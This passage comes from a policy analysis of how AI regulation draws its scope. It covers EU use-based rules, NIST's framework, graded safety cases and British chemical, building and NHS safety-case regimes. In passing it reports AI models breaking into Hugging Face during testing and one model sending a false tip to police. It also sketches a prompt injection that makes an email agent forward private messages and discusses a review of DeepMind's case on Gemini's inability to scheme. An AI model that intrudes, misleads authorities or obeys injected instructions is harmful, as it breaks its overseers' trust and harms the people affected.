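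The replacement, SB 26-189, still draws the line by use, applying when automated technology "materially influences" an important decision about someone in one of the fields it covers. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that it drops the original act's duty of care and yearly assessments but retains duties to disclose and keep records, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

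Colorado kept nearly the same kind of scope but reduced the duties, which suggests that a use-based rule is politically fragile when it requires a lot of work. California's frontier law applies to a handful of AI companies, whereas a law on hiring, lending and housing decisions affects employers, banks and landlords across the state, all of whom have political representation.

### A model with no single use

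The main weakness of a use-based rule is that a general-purpose model has no single use. People can use the same model to write poetry, hire staff or hack computers. Annex III doesn't list hacking or making weapons, and no company would market a product for making pathogens, so the dangers that concern Wasil and colleagues can't by themselves make a model high-risk under this rule.

The rule also applies too late for some of them. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was testing them internally and had not sold them for any purpose. The AI Act generally doesn't cover testing before a system goes on the market, and the test would not have fit any of the fields in the high-risk rules.

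The Commission's draft guidelines try to close the gap for ordinary uses. Under the draft, if a provider presents its chatbot as suitable for everything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the whole chatbot counts as high-risk, even if most customers use it for other things. Banning its use for hiring in the terms of service doesn't change this if the advertising shows the chatbot ranking applicants. The law firm Paul, Weiss advises companies that sell access to language models or AI agents to exclude high-risk uses in all their contracts, marketing and technical documents.

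Most providers will probably take that advice, because writing an exclusion is much cheaper than meeting the high-risk requirements. The duty then passes to whoever ignores the exclusion. Suppose a recruitment agency with five employees loads 300 CVs into a chatbot that excludes hiring, and asks for the best ten. By changing the chatbot's intended purpose, the agency could become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves. It has never seen the training data and can't assess the model. The original provider would normally have to help with documents and technical access, but the Omnibus keeps an exception for providers that have clearly ruled out turning their system into a high-risk one. The chatbot company would then not have to give the agency the information it needs to fulfil its duties.

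A software company that builds a hiring product on another company's model is in a better position, because the two must agree in writing on the information and access the software company needs. The Omnibus also puts the EU's AI Office in charge of most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, so one authority can examine both the model and the product.

Lawmakers can write a rule on misuse that covers general-purpose systems, as the Omnibus did when it banned AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026 the ban has applied to systems intended for this, and to any system that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without significant technical changes, if its provider lacks reasonable safeguards. The second part is close to a capability rule, because it depends on what a system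 can do as well as on what its provider sells it for. But an authority can often check an image generator by trying prompts, whereas checking whether a model can help with pathogens takes specialists and months of work.

### Where the approach works well

A use-based rule concentrates effort on uses where a mistake would hurt someone. A small model that reads X-rays in a hospital is usually high-risk, while a huge model that writes poems isn't, unless its maker also offers it for high-risk work. The Dutch risk-scoring model for childcare benefits would probably be high-risk too, because Annex III of the EU AI Act includes decisions on public benefits.

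A hiring tool stays on the list even if better algorithms make it ten times cheaper to train, so nobody has to lower a threshold every year. The list does need updating when people find new uses for AI. The Commission reviews it annually and can add uses within the eight existing fields without new legislation, but covering a dangerous use in any other field would require a new law.

The rule is cruder within each field. It puts a tool that a single bakery uses to hire two people a year in the same class as one that screens millions of applicants. The European Parliament and Council reduced paperwork based on the provider's size, not on how many people its system affects.

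### The six systems under a use-based rule

The table applies the EU's high-risk rules alone, leaving aside its separate duties for general-purpose models.

| System | High-risk by use? |
|---|---|
| A: leading closed model | Not as a model. A chatbot built on it is high-risk if its provider doesn't exclude high-risk uses |
| B: equally capable, trained with less compute | Same as A |
| C: distilled open-weight model | Not as a model. Someone who builds a hiring tool on it becomes a provider |
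| D: protein-design model | No, unless it becomes part of a regulated product such as a medical device |
| E: CV-screening tool | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 unless an older version is exempt |
| F: spam filter | No |

The rule covers E but not F, which none of the other scope rules could do. It treats A and B alike, but does not address the hacking and biological risks they share. The EU leaves those risks to its separate rules for general-purpose models. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), the Act regulates these models based on their capabilities.

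Even together, the two sets of rules leave gaps for C and D. C is below the compute threshold for systemic risk, and its weights have no intended purpose listed in Annex III. The general-purpose rules don't cover D, and Annex III doesn't list protein design. If D's developer built it solely for scientific research, the Act doesn't apply to it.

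## Frameworks that cover every AI system, with effort graded to risk

Each scope rule so far leaves out some system that can do serious harm. A framework for all AI leaves none out, but it has to suit a spam filter as well as a frontier model. The best-known example is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), which Congress called for in a 2020 law. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that produces outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions for given objectives. All six example systems fit that definition. NIST wrote the framework for organisations of any size, in any sector, that design, develop, deploy or use AI.

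### The four functions

NIST divides risk management into four functions, which together contain 72 desired outcomes. "Govern" covers who in the organisation is responsible, how much risk the organisation accepts and which AI systems it has. "Map" covers the setting of a particular system, including its purpose, its users and what could go wrong. "Measure" means testing the system and tracking its risks, and "manage" means deciding what to do about them, including whether to go ahead. Most users would set up governance first, then map, measure and manage each system, and repeat the process as the system changes.

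The table applies the functions to system F, the spam filter, and system A, the leading closed model. The details are invented.

| Function | F: spam filter | A: leading closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Govern | The email provider puts one manager in charge and decides that the filter may hide at most 1 in 1,000 genuine messages | Executives take responsibility for the model and decide what chance of each catastrophe they will accept |
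| Map | Staff list what users could lose, such as an invoice or a job offer, and which languages the filter handles badly | Staff list intended uses and likely misuses, including those in customers' products that they don't control |
| Measure | Staff run the filter on 20,000 genuine messages and count the mistakes | Staff test for dangerous abilities, monitor use and record the risks they can't measure |
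| Manage | The provider keeps flagged messages in a folder that users can search | The company decides whether to release the model, who may use it and how to withdraw it |

The work on the filter might take a few days. If the filter hides 12 of the 20,000 genuine messages, or 0.06%, the provider can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%, which meets its own limit.

The developer of A can't do the same for a catastrophe. To show with the same confidence, by testing alone, that an event happens in fewer than 1 in 100,000 uses, the developer would need about 300,000 independent trials in which the event never happened. Nobody can run even one realistic trial of a pandemic. NIST asks organisations to document the risks they can't measure, and says that being unable to measure a risk doesn't mean it is high or low. Under affirmative safety, being unable to measure the risk would count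 against the developer.

The framework also draws attention to risks that other scope rules would miss. NIST suggests giving higher initial priority to systems trained on large amounts of personal data. A spam filter learns from people's email, so a careful provider might spend more time on privacy than on invoices wrongly marked as spam.

### What makes the breadth possible

NIST's framework is voluntary. Its users can choose some of the outcomes and ignore the rest, depending on their resources, and NIST says the actions are not a checklist. NIST also sets no level of acceptable risk, because it considers this highly dependent on context. Where no law or industry rule sets a level, it tells organisations to define a reasonable one themselves. The maker of a spam filter and the developer of a frontier model can therefore both stop after a few days' work without departing from the framework.

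One of the 72 outcomes comes close to affirmative safety. It calls for a system that "is demonstrated to be safe" before deployment, with a remaining risk no higher than the organisation's tolerance. Wasil and colleagues would have a regulator set that tolerance and check the demonstration, while NIST leaves both to the organisation.

NIST's firmest statement, in a passage on setting priorities, is that an organisation should safely stop developing and deploying a system that is about to do significant harm, is already doing severe harm or could cause a catastrophe, and should not resume until it can manage the risks. An organisation can usually recognise severe harm that is already happening, but it is much harder to tell when, in NIST's words, "catastrophic risks are present". Every frontier developer should probably stop if any chance of catastrophe counts, but perhaps none should if only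 a large chance does. NIST gives no probability, so the decision is left to the company, which would lose money by stopping.

NIST acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has settled how much risk is tolerable. Frontier models are probably the clearest example.

### Profiles for particular kinds of AI

NIST adds detail through profiles, which are versions of the framework for particular settings or technologies. A hiring profile, for example, could specify which groups of applicants the vendor of a CV-screening tool should compare. Other profiles cover technologies used across industries, such as large language models.

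Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) argued in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* that frontier systems needed their own profile. They found that NIST treated catastrophic risk more as a challenge for the framework than as a subject for detailed guidance. A general-purpose model can be used in many sectors, so one flaw could cause failures in several high-stakes fields at once. They also drafted guidance that NIST could add directly, including a scale for rating the size of an impact. They took most of the scale from an existing NIST publication and added factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society.

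Barrett and colleagues also recognised that guidance detailed enough for one industry may be useless in another. They tried to find a middle level of detail and to avoid unreasonable costs. Barrett and other Berkeley researchers later wrote a profile for general-purpose models. It asks developers to set risk thresholds, which the main framework leaves open.

NIST published its own generative AI profile in July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page. The profile suggests more than 200 actions for managing 12 risks, including harmful bias, confident false statements, and help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It is much more useful to a frontier developer than the general framework, but it is still voluntary and sets no limit on risk. In April 2026, NIST released a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure.

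### The revisions of 2025 and 2026

NIST had planned a formal review by 2028, but the White House brought it forward. In July 2025 the White House told the agency in its AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to NIST's *Executive Summary* page. One of the 19 categories in version 1.0 covers diversity and inclusion in the workforce, so NIST will probably remove it. The instruction doesn't mention bias in general, so the outcome on testing systems for fairness, which matters most for the CV-screening tool, could remain.

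On 9 December NIST (2026) released a draft of the successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment. "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. An executive order told federal agencies to use the term, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026), so the new name doesn't mean that NIST has narrowed the framework to the most advanced systems. The diagram published with the draft keeps the same four functions, but under NIST's numbering system the change from 1.0 to 2.0 marks a major revision.

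### Certificates and legal rewards

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from December 2023, is similarly broad and applies to organisations of any size that develop, provide or use AI. They must assess the risks of their systems and the effects on people and society, then choose from a list of controls and explain any that they leave out. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard, whereas NIST's framework has no such certification. But the certificate covers the organisation's procedures for managing AI and doesn't show that any particular model is safe.

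A voluntary framework can still have legal effects. Barrett and colleagues call it "soft law", because courts or insurers may expect a company to have made reasonable use of it. If qualified women sued because the CV-screening tool had rejected them, the vendor's lawyers would want to show that the company had followed NIST's guidance on bias.

Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, prohibits a short list of practices, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A company can escape liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile or another recognised framework. Colorado's repealed 2024 act would have offered a similar defence to companies that followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001.

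The defence in the Texas law is of little use to the maker of a spam filter, who is unlikely to break that law anyway. Courts would also have to decide what "substantial" compliance means for a document that lets its users pick the parts they want. The law refers to the most recent version of the profile, so the conditions for the defence change when NIST revises the profile.

### Does any of this work?

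There is little evidence that NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is effective. In 2023 NIST left evaluating it to future work. NIST collects examples of organisations that use the framework, but these don't show how many do, or how thoroughly. No published study seems to have measured whether organisations that use it have fewer AI failures than similar ones that don't.

Such a study would be hard to do well. Careful companies are more likely to adopt a framework, so they might have fewer failures even if the framework did nothing. They might also appear to have more failures, because a company that monitors its systems finds more to report. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, and in July 2026 one of its models sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Certified companies can therefore still have incidents, but it is unknown whether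 Anthropic would have had more without the certificate.

### A safety case for a spam filter

Graded effort falls between a voluntary framework for everyone and a full safety case for a few companies. Everyone has a duty, but the depth of evidence required rises with the risk. Nuclear safety and health software already have duties of this kind. The approach is possible in AI because a developer can often show quickly that a weak system can't cause a catastrophe, which is called an inability argument.

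Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe the parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system, evidence is something that establishes facts, such as test results, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. They demonstrate their templates on a government system that evaluates tenders, which is much closer to the CV-screening tool than to a frontier model. For the spam filter, the whole case could fit on a page:

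- Claim: the filter can't cause mass casualties or similar harm to society in any realistic setting, even if someone steals it.
- Argument: the filter produces only a score between 0 and 1, and the mail program uses the score only to choose a folder. The filter can't write text, run code or connect to other computers. Someone could retrain a stolen copy for another purpose, but would gain almost nothing over starting from scratch. If a fault sent every message to the spam folder, users could still find their mail there and the provider could switch the filter off.
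- Evidence: the filter's code and list of permissions, a test showing that the mail program ignores anything except a score, and a record of staff switching the filter off in a drill.

The point about switching the filter off is a very simple control argument. The case also doesn't cover hidden invoices. The filter can hide an invoice, so an inability argument wouldn't work there, and the provider would add its test on 20,000 messages to the case.

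The page stays valid only while the filter remains the same kind of program. If the provider replaced it with an AI agent, built on system A, that also answers routine mail, a stranger could hide instructions in an email and trick the agent into forwarding private messages. The claim might still be true, but the argument for it would no longer hold. Lee and colleagues point out that a model's supplier may also update it without the product maker's control. A short case should therefore list the changes that would invalidate it, such as letting the system write text or use tools.

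### Why the argument gets harder as models improve

An inability argument for a general-purpose model needs much more evidence than a list of permissions. The developer must show that the model fails the red team's test tasks even after training on them, and these tasks must be easier than causing the real harm. Clymer and colleagues also require the developer to show that this training reliably brings out whatever ability the model has, and that the model will stay incapable throughout deployment, even as it learns or people modify it.

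All of this is nearly trivial for the spam filter. It is still manageable for a language model that fails every task badly, because even a mediocre red team's tests leave a wide margin for error. That margin shrinks as models improve. When a model that used to fail at the first step of a task can complete half of it, a better prompt or a new tool might let it finish.

Once the model passes a test task, the developer can't use that task to show that the model is unable to cause the real harm, even if it still couldn't. The developer can design a harder task, but harder tasks are closer to the harmful activity itself, so they cost more and are more dangerous to run. For example, watching novices carry out a harmless laboratory procedure with the model's help takes months and costs more than asking the model to plan one.

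Google DeepMind published an inability case for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, arguing that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming (secretly pursuing goals its developer didn't intend). Stephen Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) reviewed it in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Much of their difficulty was working out what the case covered. They couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to decide on deployment or written it only as research. The main claim was very broad, but the case seemed to cover only harm from misaligned goals, and it was unclear whether that included a person misusing a scheming model.

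The case didn't define "severe harm" either, so the reviewers chose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths in a single incident. They didn't know whether the "model" included tools and long-term memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant use by one team or by Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case also didn't explain what would make it expire. This matters because some abilities that would undermine the case, such as a model's awareness of its own situation, also make a product more useful, so the developer has a reason to build them.

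The review took six people about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months. At that rate, the team of 55 reviewers in the earlier example could complete 165 reviews a year. If each case needed three rounds of questions and answers, they could handle 55 cases, about twice the 27 assumed earlier. This estimate may be optimistic, since the case covered one kind of risk and the reviewers completed only one round. But they also spent part of their time filling in information that the developer could have supplied. A regulator could refuse to start until a case defined its scope.

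### Lighter duties in the EU code

The EU's code of practice varies the effort it requires among the most advanced models. A company can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model only if the new model scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no change that would materially increase the risk. The reference model is normally one that has been through the code's full risk assessment or that was on the market before the code appeared.

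If the developer of model A releases a smaller, cheaper version with the same safeguards and lower scores, the code doesn't require it to use outside evaluators or publish a summary of its safety report for that version. This saves reviewers from examining nearly the same model twice. The quick benchmarks are the weak point, because a model can score lower overall and still be better at the one step of an attack that people previously couldn't complete. If the reference model turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference model or take on the full duties.

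Under the code, small and medium-sized companies can ask the AI Office for support and simpler ways to comply, but a small company with a dangerous model still has to assess and reduce its risks. This is better than SB 53's revenue threshold, which exempts smaller developers from assessing catastrophic risk.

### The BIG argument

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, University of York, 2025) calls for safety cases for every kind of AI and proposes one overall structure for both narrow systems and products built on frontier models. "BIG" stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. A balanced case weighs safety together with other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. An integrated case connects the social and ethical questions to the technical evidence. A grounded case follows long-established safety practice, which includes considering context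 and matching effort to risk.

For the CV-screening tool, the vendor would begin the argument by asking who benefits from faster hiring, who bears the risk of an unfair rejection and whether that trade-off is fair. The vendor would then show that the whole hiring process is acceptable, including what the recruiter does with the ranking, and finally that the model performs as that process requires. The developer of a product built on a frontier model would also have to address abilities that nobody designed.

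This approach suits the CV-screening tool better than Wasil and colleagues' proposal does, because it requires a justification for the tool even if the tool's effects aren't society-wide. It suits a frontier model with no single use less well, because much of the argument depends on knowing the context. A regulator must still decide how short the case for a low-risk system can be.

### The six systems under graded effort

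A law could combine these ideas by giving every developer a duty and using tests or the field of use to decide how much each one has to show.

| System | What the developer provides | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| A: leading closed model | Full safety case | The regulator, before release |
| B: equally capable, trained with less compute | Full safety case | The regulator, before release |
| C: distilled open-weight model | Inability case with a capability test, or a full case if the test finds a dangerous ability | The regulator, before the weights become public |
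| D: protein-design model | The same, with a specialised biology test | Biology specialists, before release |
| E: CV-screening tool | Short case with error rates for different groups | An auditor, from time to time |
| F: spam filter | One page | Nobody, except in a spot check or after a complaint |

This is the first design that covers all six systems and still treats them differently. US bank supervision uses a similar design within one industry. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has given its examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI in everyday business such as credit decisions, payments and fraud detection, with an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. Unlike users of NIST's framework, banks already have examiners who can ask to see their work.

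### Objections and replies

Critics of broad duties expect box-ticking. A vendor could copy the spam filter's page from a template, or have a chatbot write it in seconds, without thinking about the product. Reusable templates like those of Lee and colleagues make this easier, though they also make honest cases less work to write. The best defence is to ask for facts that someone can check, such as whether the program can connect to the internet, rather than assurances like "we take safety seriously". If the vendor signs the page and the law punishes false statements, even a copied page has some value, because the vendor has to consider whether it is true.

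Broad duties could also take attention away from the most dangerous systems. Suppose developers sell 100,000 products a year that they class as low-risk, and a reviewer needs half a day to read each short safety case. Reading them all would take 50,000 working days, or about 227 full-time reviewers. Checking 1% would take only two or three reviewers, but a random 1% sample would have only a 1% chance of including any particular dangerous system that its developer had classed as low-risk. The regulator would do better to choose cases by warning signs, such as a model distilled from a frontier model or trained on biological data.

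The benefits must also justify the developers' time. At $2,000 each, 100,000 short cases would cost $200 million, the same as 20 frontier safety cases at the $10 million each assumed earlier. If writing the case led one developer in 1,000 to find and fix a problem worth $2 million, the benefit would just equal the cost. Nobody knows how often that would happen. A ten-question form that took an hour and cost $100 would reduce the total to $10 million, which one such discovery in 20,000 products would cover. Graded effort therefore makes sense only if the lowest level is very light, and a legislature under pressure to look strict may not keep it that way.

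The objection that a general framework sets no enforceable minimum requirements is correct for NIST's version, since even its advice to stop is not binding. A law can add them without changing the framework, by setting risk thresholds for the highest tier and requiring approval before release. But the law must then define that tier, which raises all the same difficulties with compute, company size and tested capability.

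The mistakes would be less serious, though. If SB 53's compute threshold misses system B, the state receives no risk assessment for it. If a graded rule puts B in too low a tier, its developer has still signed a statement that B can't do certain things. If a regulator, a rival or a user sees B do one of those things, they can point to the statement, and the regulator can demand a full safety case.

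## Where older safety-case regimes drew the line

Other industries used fixed thresholds, tiers and universal duties long before anyone proposed them for AI. Three British regimes and the international nuclear safety standards show how each approach works.

| Regime | Who must make a safety case | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical sites, Great Britain | Operators that hold more than a set quantity of dangerous substances | Safety and environmental regulators |
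| Residential towers, England | Whoever manages an occupied building of at least 18 metres or seven storeys | The Building Safety Regulator |
| NHS health software, England | Every manufacturer | Mainly the NHS body that buys it |
| Nuclear safety, worldwide | Almost every operator, in more depth where radiation could do more harm | The national nuclear regulator |

### Chemical sites and the sum rule

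British law sorts chemical sites into two tiers by how many tonnes of dangerous substances they hold. Under *The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* (COMAH), operators in both tiers must notify the authorities before they build, write a policy for preventing major accidents, and demonstrate that they have taken all necessary measures. Upper-tier operators must also write a safety report, which is COMAH's version of a safety case. Operators in both tiers therefore bear the burden of proof, and the upper threshold mainly affects how much evidence they must put in writing. Under SB 53, by contrast, a frontier developer below the revenue threshold does not have to provide any evidence about danger.

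Each substance has its own thresholds.

| Substance | Lower tier (tonnes) | Upper tier (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|
| Phosgene | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Chlorine | 10 | 25 |
| Bromine | 20 | 100 |
| Anhydrous ammonia | 50 | 200 |
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 50 | 200 |
| Petrol | 2,500 | 25,000 |

The upper threshold for petrol is about 33,000 times the one for phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War. AI laws, by contrast, mostly apply one compute threshold to every kind of danger. President Biden's revoked order was an exception because it set a lower threshold for models trained on biological data.

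A site can also reach the upper tier without reaching the upper threshold for any one substance. The operator divides the quantity of each substance by its threshold and adds up the results:

q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + q₃/Q₃ + … ≥ 1

Here q is the quantity on site and Q is the upper threshold for that substance. A site with 15 tonnes of chlorine and 100 tonnes of ammonia gets

15/25 + 100/200 = 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1

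so it is in the upper tier. It was already in the lower tier, because it holds more than 10 tonnes of chlorine and more than 50 of ammonia, so the sum adds the duty to write a safety report. Without the sum rule, an operator could keep 24 tonnes of chlorine beside 199 tonnes of ammonia, almost twice the limit, and never write one.

Operators calculate a separate sum for health, physical and environmental hazards, adding only substances that share that type of hazard. Chlorine and ammonia are added together because both are toxic to breathe. A site with 60 tonnes of bromine (0.6) and 100 tonnes of liquefied petroleum gas (0.5) stays in the lower tier because the two figures are not added together, since bromine is toxic and petroleum gas is flammable.

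None of the compute thresholds in the EU, California, New York or Illinois adds together the compute used for a company's separate models. A company could train two models with 6 × 10^25 FLOP each and stay below California's threshold, even though their total of 1.2 × 10^26 would exceed it. The spending tests in AB 1 and SB 27 come closest to adding models together, because they count a company's yearly spending on frontier research across projects, although SB 27 leaves out research on smaller models.

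COMAH's rule of adding quantities together would work poorly for training compute. One fire can release both a site's chlorine and its ammonia, so both quantities add to the danger. Ten similar chatbots trained with 10^25 FLOP each would reach 10^26 in total but might contain little more knowledge than one of them. The sum would also miss Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, in which a capable agent becomes dangerous when it works with a much weaker model with knowledge of biological weapons, because the weaker model might add only 1% to the total.

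COMAH handles small quantities better. An operator ignores a substance present at 2% or less of its threshold quantity, but only if it is kept where it can't set off a major accident elsewhere on the site. An AI law could similarly exempt a company's small models unless one of them could supply a step that a larger model lacks. Testers would have to run the models together to find out, which takes more work than adding up FLOP.

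*The Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015* also requires operators to count dangerous substances that a process could foreseeably produce if they lost control of it, even if none is normally present. The nearest equivalent in AI would be to count abilities that users could foreseeably bring out with fine-tuning or better tools. If a substance fits no official category but could cause a similar accident, the operator must provisionally put it in the closest one. A rule like this for AI would help with the protein-design model, system D, which is too specialised for the EU's general-purpose rules and has no listed use in Annex III. The provisional category would at least apply until biology specialists had tested the model.

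Putting a site in the right tier doesn't guarantee a good safety report. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at Buncefield, an oil depot north of London that was in the top tier of an earlier version of the regulations. The explosion injured 43 people and cost about £1 billion. The people assessing such depots had treated a large pool of burning fuel as the worst realistic accident and had not imagined an explosion on that scale. A red team testing an AI model can also fail to imagine the harm that later occurs.

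The comparison's main weakness is that tonnes are a much more stable measure than FLOP. A tonne of chlorine will be as poisonous in 2036 as it is today, whereas better algorithms let developers do more with the same compute every year. An inspector can also check how much chlorine is in a tank. A site with 25 tonnes can release at most 25 tonnes, but there is no similar limit on what a model trained with 10^25 FLOP can do.

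### Why English law uses height

After a fire at Grenfell Tower in London killed 72 people in 2017, Parliament created a stricter regime for "higher-risk buildings". These generally have at least two homes and are at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. Builders need the Building Safety Regulator's approval before they start work. Once people live in the building, whoever is mainly responsible for it must write a safety case report, and must apply for a certificate when the regulator asks.

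Dame Judith Hackitt, who led the first official review after the fire, had proposed a line at ten storeys. According to the regulator's later review, *Definition of higher-risk buildings* (2025), the government went lower because many of those it consulted thought ten storeys covered too few buildings. They also worried that developers would get around a rule based on height alone, for example by fitting in an extra floor under 18 metres, so the government added an alternative test of seven storeys.

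In 2024 the public inquiry into the fire called a definition based only on height "essentially arbitrary in nature". It considered a building's use more relevant, especially whether vulnerable people who would struggle to escape were likely to be there. The government asked the regulator to review the definition, which the regulator defended with figures on fire deaths.

| Type of building | Deaths per 1,000 fires, April 2010 to March 2025 |
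|---|---|
| Flats, 10 or more storeys | 10.8 |
| Flats, 4 to 9 storeys | 4.3 |
| Flats, 1 to 3 storeys | 5.7 |
| Hotels, hostels and similar | 1.85 |
| Hospitals and other medical buildings | 0.82 |

The regulator sees a direct correlation between height and the risk of death, but the figures support Hackitt's ten-storey threshold much better than one of seven. Fires in flats of four to nine storeys were less deadly than fires in the lowest blocks, and the statistics don't separate buildings of seven to nine storeys from shorter ones. The figure for the tallest blocks includes Grenfell, which raises it considerably.

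The hospital figure supports the regulator better. Many hospital patients can't use the stairs, yet few die in fires, probably because hospitals have trained staff and their own safety rules. So vulnerability alone is a poor guide to risk. But those safeguards don't protect a wheelchair user on the fifth floor of an ordinary block, which has no staff and is below the line.

The regulator's strongest argument is that two people who look at the same building will agree on whether it is higher-risk, whereas its residents' vulnerability changes whenever someone moves in or is injured. Legislators choose compute over tested capability for the same certainty, and they accept the same kind of error.

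In December 2025 the regulator and the government decided to keep the height threshold and review the evidence at least once a year. The government's *Progress report September 2026* (2026) marks the inquiry's recommendation as complete because the inquiry had asked only for a review. Lowering the threshold to 11 metres would have added 71,000 to 79,000 buildings, making the class about seven times as large, and the regulator was already struggling to handle the buildings already covered.

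### When the regulator can't keep up

The regulator checks plans for building work and, separately, the safety cases of occupied towers. It fell behind on both.

The law gives the Building Safety Regulator 12 weeks to decide on a new building and eight weeks to decide on work to an existing one. Some applicants waited up to a year, according to a House of Lords committee chair's speech in Westminster Brief's *The Building Safety Regulator* (2026). Housing Today (2026) reported that in August 2025 the median approval time for new buildings was 43 weeks and the regulator approved only 39% of applications. The regulator's *Building control approval application data* (2026) shows a large improvement by November 2026, though not enough to meet the legal limits.

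| Type of work | Legal limit | Median time, 12 weeks to 1 November 2026 | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| New towers and conversions | 12 weeks for new towers | 20 weeks | 95% |
| Repairs to unsafe exteriors and similar | 8 weeks | 32 weeks | 93% |
| Internal refurbishment | 8 weeks | 30 weeks | 91% |

A shortage of experts was one cause. Each application needed a team from several professions, and in 2025 a team took five to six weeks on average to meet for the first time. Recruitment was slow because few people have the skills, so a larger budget alone would not have solved the problem.

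Applicants caused delays too. By August 2025, 40% of applications had failed an initial check before anyone assessed the design, often because they lacked basic information that the law requires. Some of the designs that experts did assess were plainly dangerous. According to the committee's chair, several applicants' own computer models showed smoke being pumped into fire exits. Approval rates have since risen sharply, but the published figures don't show whether applications have improved, the regulator has become more lenient, or both.

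Another cause was that the regime covered too much minor work. Internal refurbishments made up 218 of the regulator's 403 decisions in the 12 weeks to 1 November, and another 1,116 were waiting. At that rate, clearing them would take 61 weeks even if no more arrived. The Lords committee complained that renovations inside single flats were tying up professionals needed for more dangerous projects. In July 2026 the government published its response to a consultation on reducing the scope of work under the regime, according to the law firm BCLP's *Building safety* (2026).

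These delays can make people less safe. Residents continue to live behind dangerous cladding while an application to remove it waits 32 weeks. An AI law that required approval for every change to a model could likewise delay a repair to its safeguards. A developer should be able to make an urgent safety fix first and justify it afterwards, as long as the fix doesn't make the model more capable.

### Fewer reviews than planned

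The safety-case reviews are a closer comparison with affirmative safety. A government factsheet, *Building Assessment Certificate*, estimated that England had about 12,500 occupied high-rise residential buildings and that the regulator would need around five years to assess them all once, which works out to about 2,500 a year.

Between April 2024 and July 2026 the regulator called in nearly 2,000 buildings, or about 890 a year, according to Fire Safety Matters' *BSR to introduce “more proportionate approach” for HRB assessments* (2026). At that pace, just calling in every building would take about 14 years. Each assessment took twice as long as expected, and in the first half of 2026 the regulator refused 66% of applications. Many described the manager's procedures without showing that those procedures controlled the risk of fire or collapse, so Feakins and colleagues' warning about "paper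 safety" in AI applies here too.

Volunteers run many of these buildings, and more than 2,000 are managed by their residents. Their difficulties with the new requirements often led to refusals and extra costs for residents. This supports the argument that fixed costs are hardest on small organisations, but having a volunteer manager doesn't reduce a building's fire risk.

In July 2026 the regulator announced that it would call in new buildings only when necessary while it redesigned the process. It will focus first on organisations that manage several towers, check a sample of others based on risk or intelligence, and give volunteers more time. Every tower still needs a safety case report, but in effect the regulator has moved from reviewing all of them to reviewing a selection.

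The regulator also had better information for choosing which buildings to review than Parliament had used to define the class. It originally ranked buildings by height, number of flats, type of construction and whether they had the most combustible kind of cladding. An AI regulator could likewise use a simple threshold to decide who must register, then use capability tests, number of users and past incidents to decide whose safety case to read first.

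AI would produce far fewer safety cases at first. Twelve frontier developers releasing two models each a year would produce 24 cases a year, compared with the 2,500 a year planned for English towers. But England had also limited its regime, to about a seventh of all residential blocks above 11 metres, and still found too few experts. AI reviewers are probably scarcer than fire engineers, and each case would be harder. A legislature should therefore hire and train reviewers before the duty starts and phase it in, beginning with the most capable models.

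### A safety case for all NHS software

In England, the NHS standard DCB0129 requires every manufacturer of health software to produce a clinical safety case, however low the risk. The manufacturer appoints a clinical safety officer, who is a clinician trained in risk management, and lists the ways its product could harm a patient. It then rates each hazard by severity and likelihood, records its response, and sets out the safety argument in a report. The amount of work can vary with the product's size and risk.

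Covering every system helps with simple software that can do serious harm. Suppose an app sends appointment reminders to patients' old phone numbers. Most of the patients who don't get the reminder would miss a routine check-up, but one might miss a cancer scan. No compute threshold or test for dangerous abilities would pick out this app. Listing its hazards might take a day and lead the manufacturer to add a warning when a message fails.

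The hospital that installs the software must make its own safety case under a companion standard, DCB0160. The manufacturer knows how the software works, but only the hospital can tell whether busy staff ignore its alerts. Component safety cases would similarly divide the work between a frontier developer and a company that builds on its model.

The weak point of a universal duty is compliance, which can fail even for a new and closely watched technology. In April 2025 NHS England told health organisations that AI scribes, which record a consultation and draft the doctor's notes, must meet standards including DCB0129. In June its national chief clinical information officer, Alec Price-Forbes, warned that scribes that did not meet the NHS's requirements were still widely used. His letter doesn't show how many products lacked a safety case.

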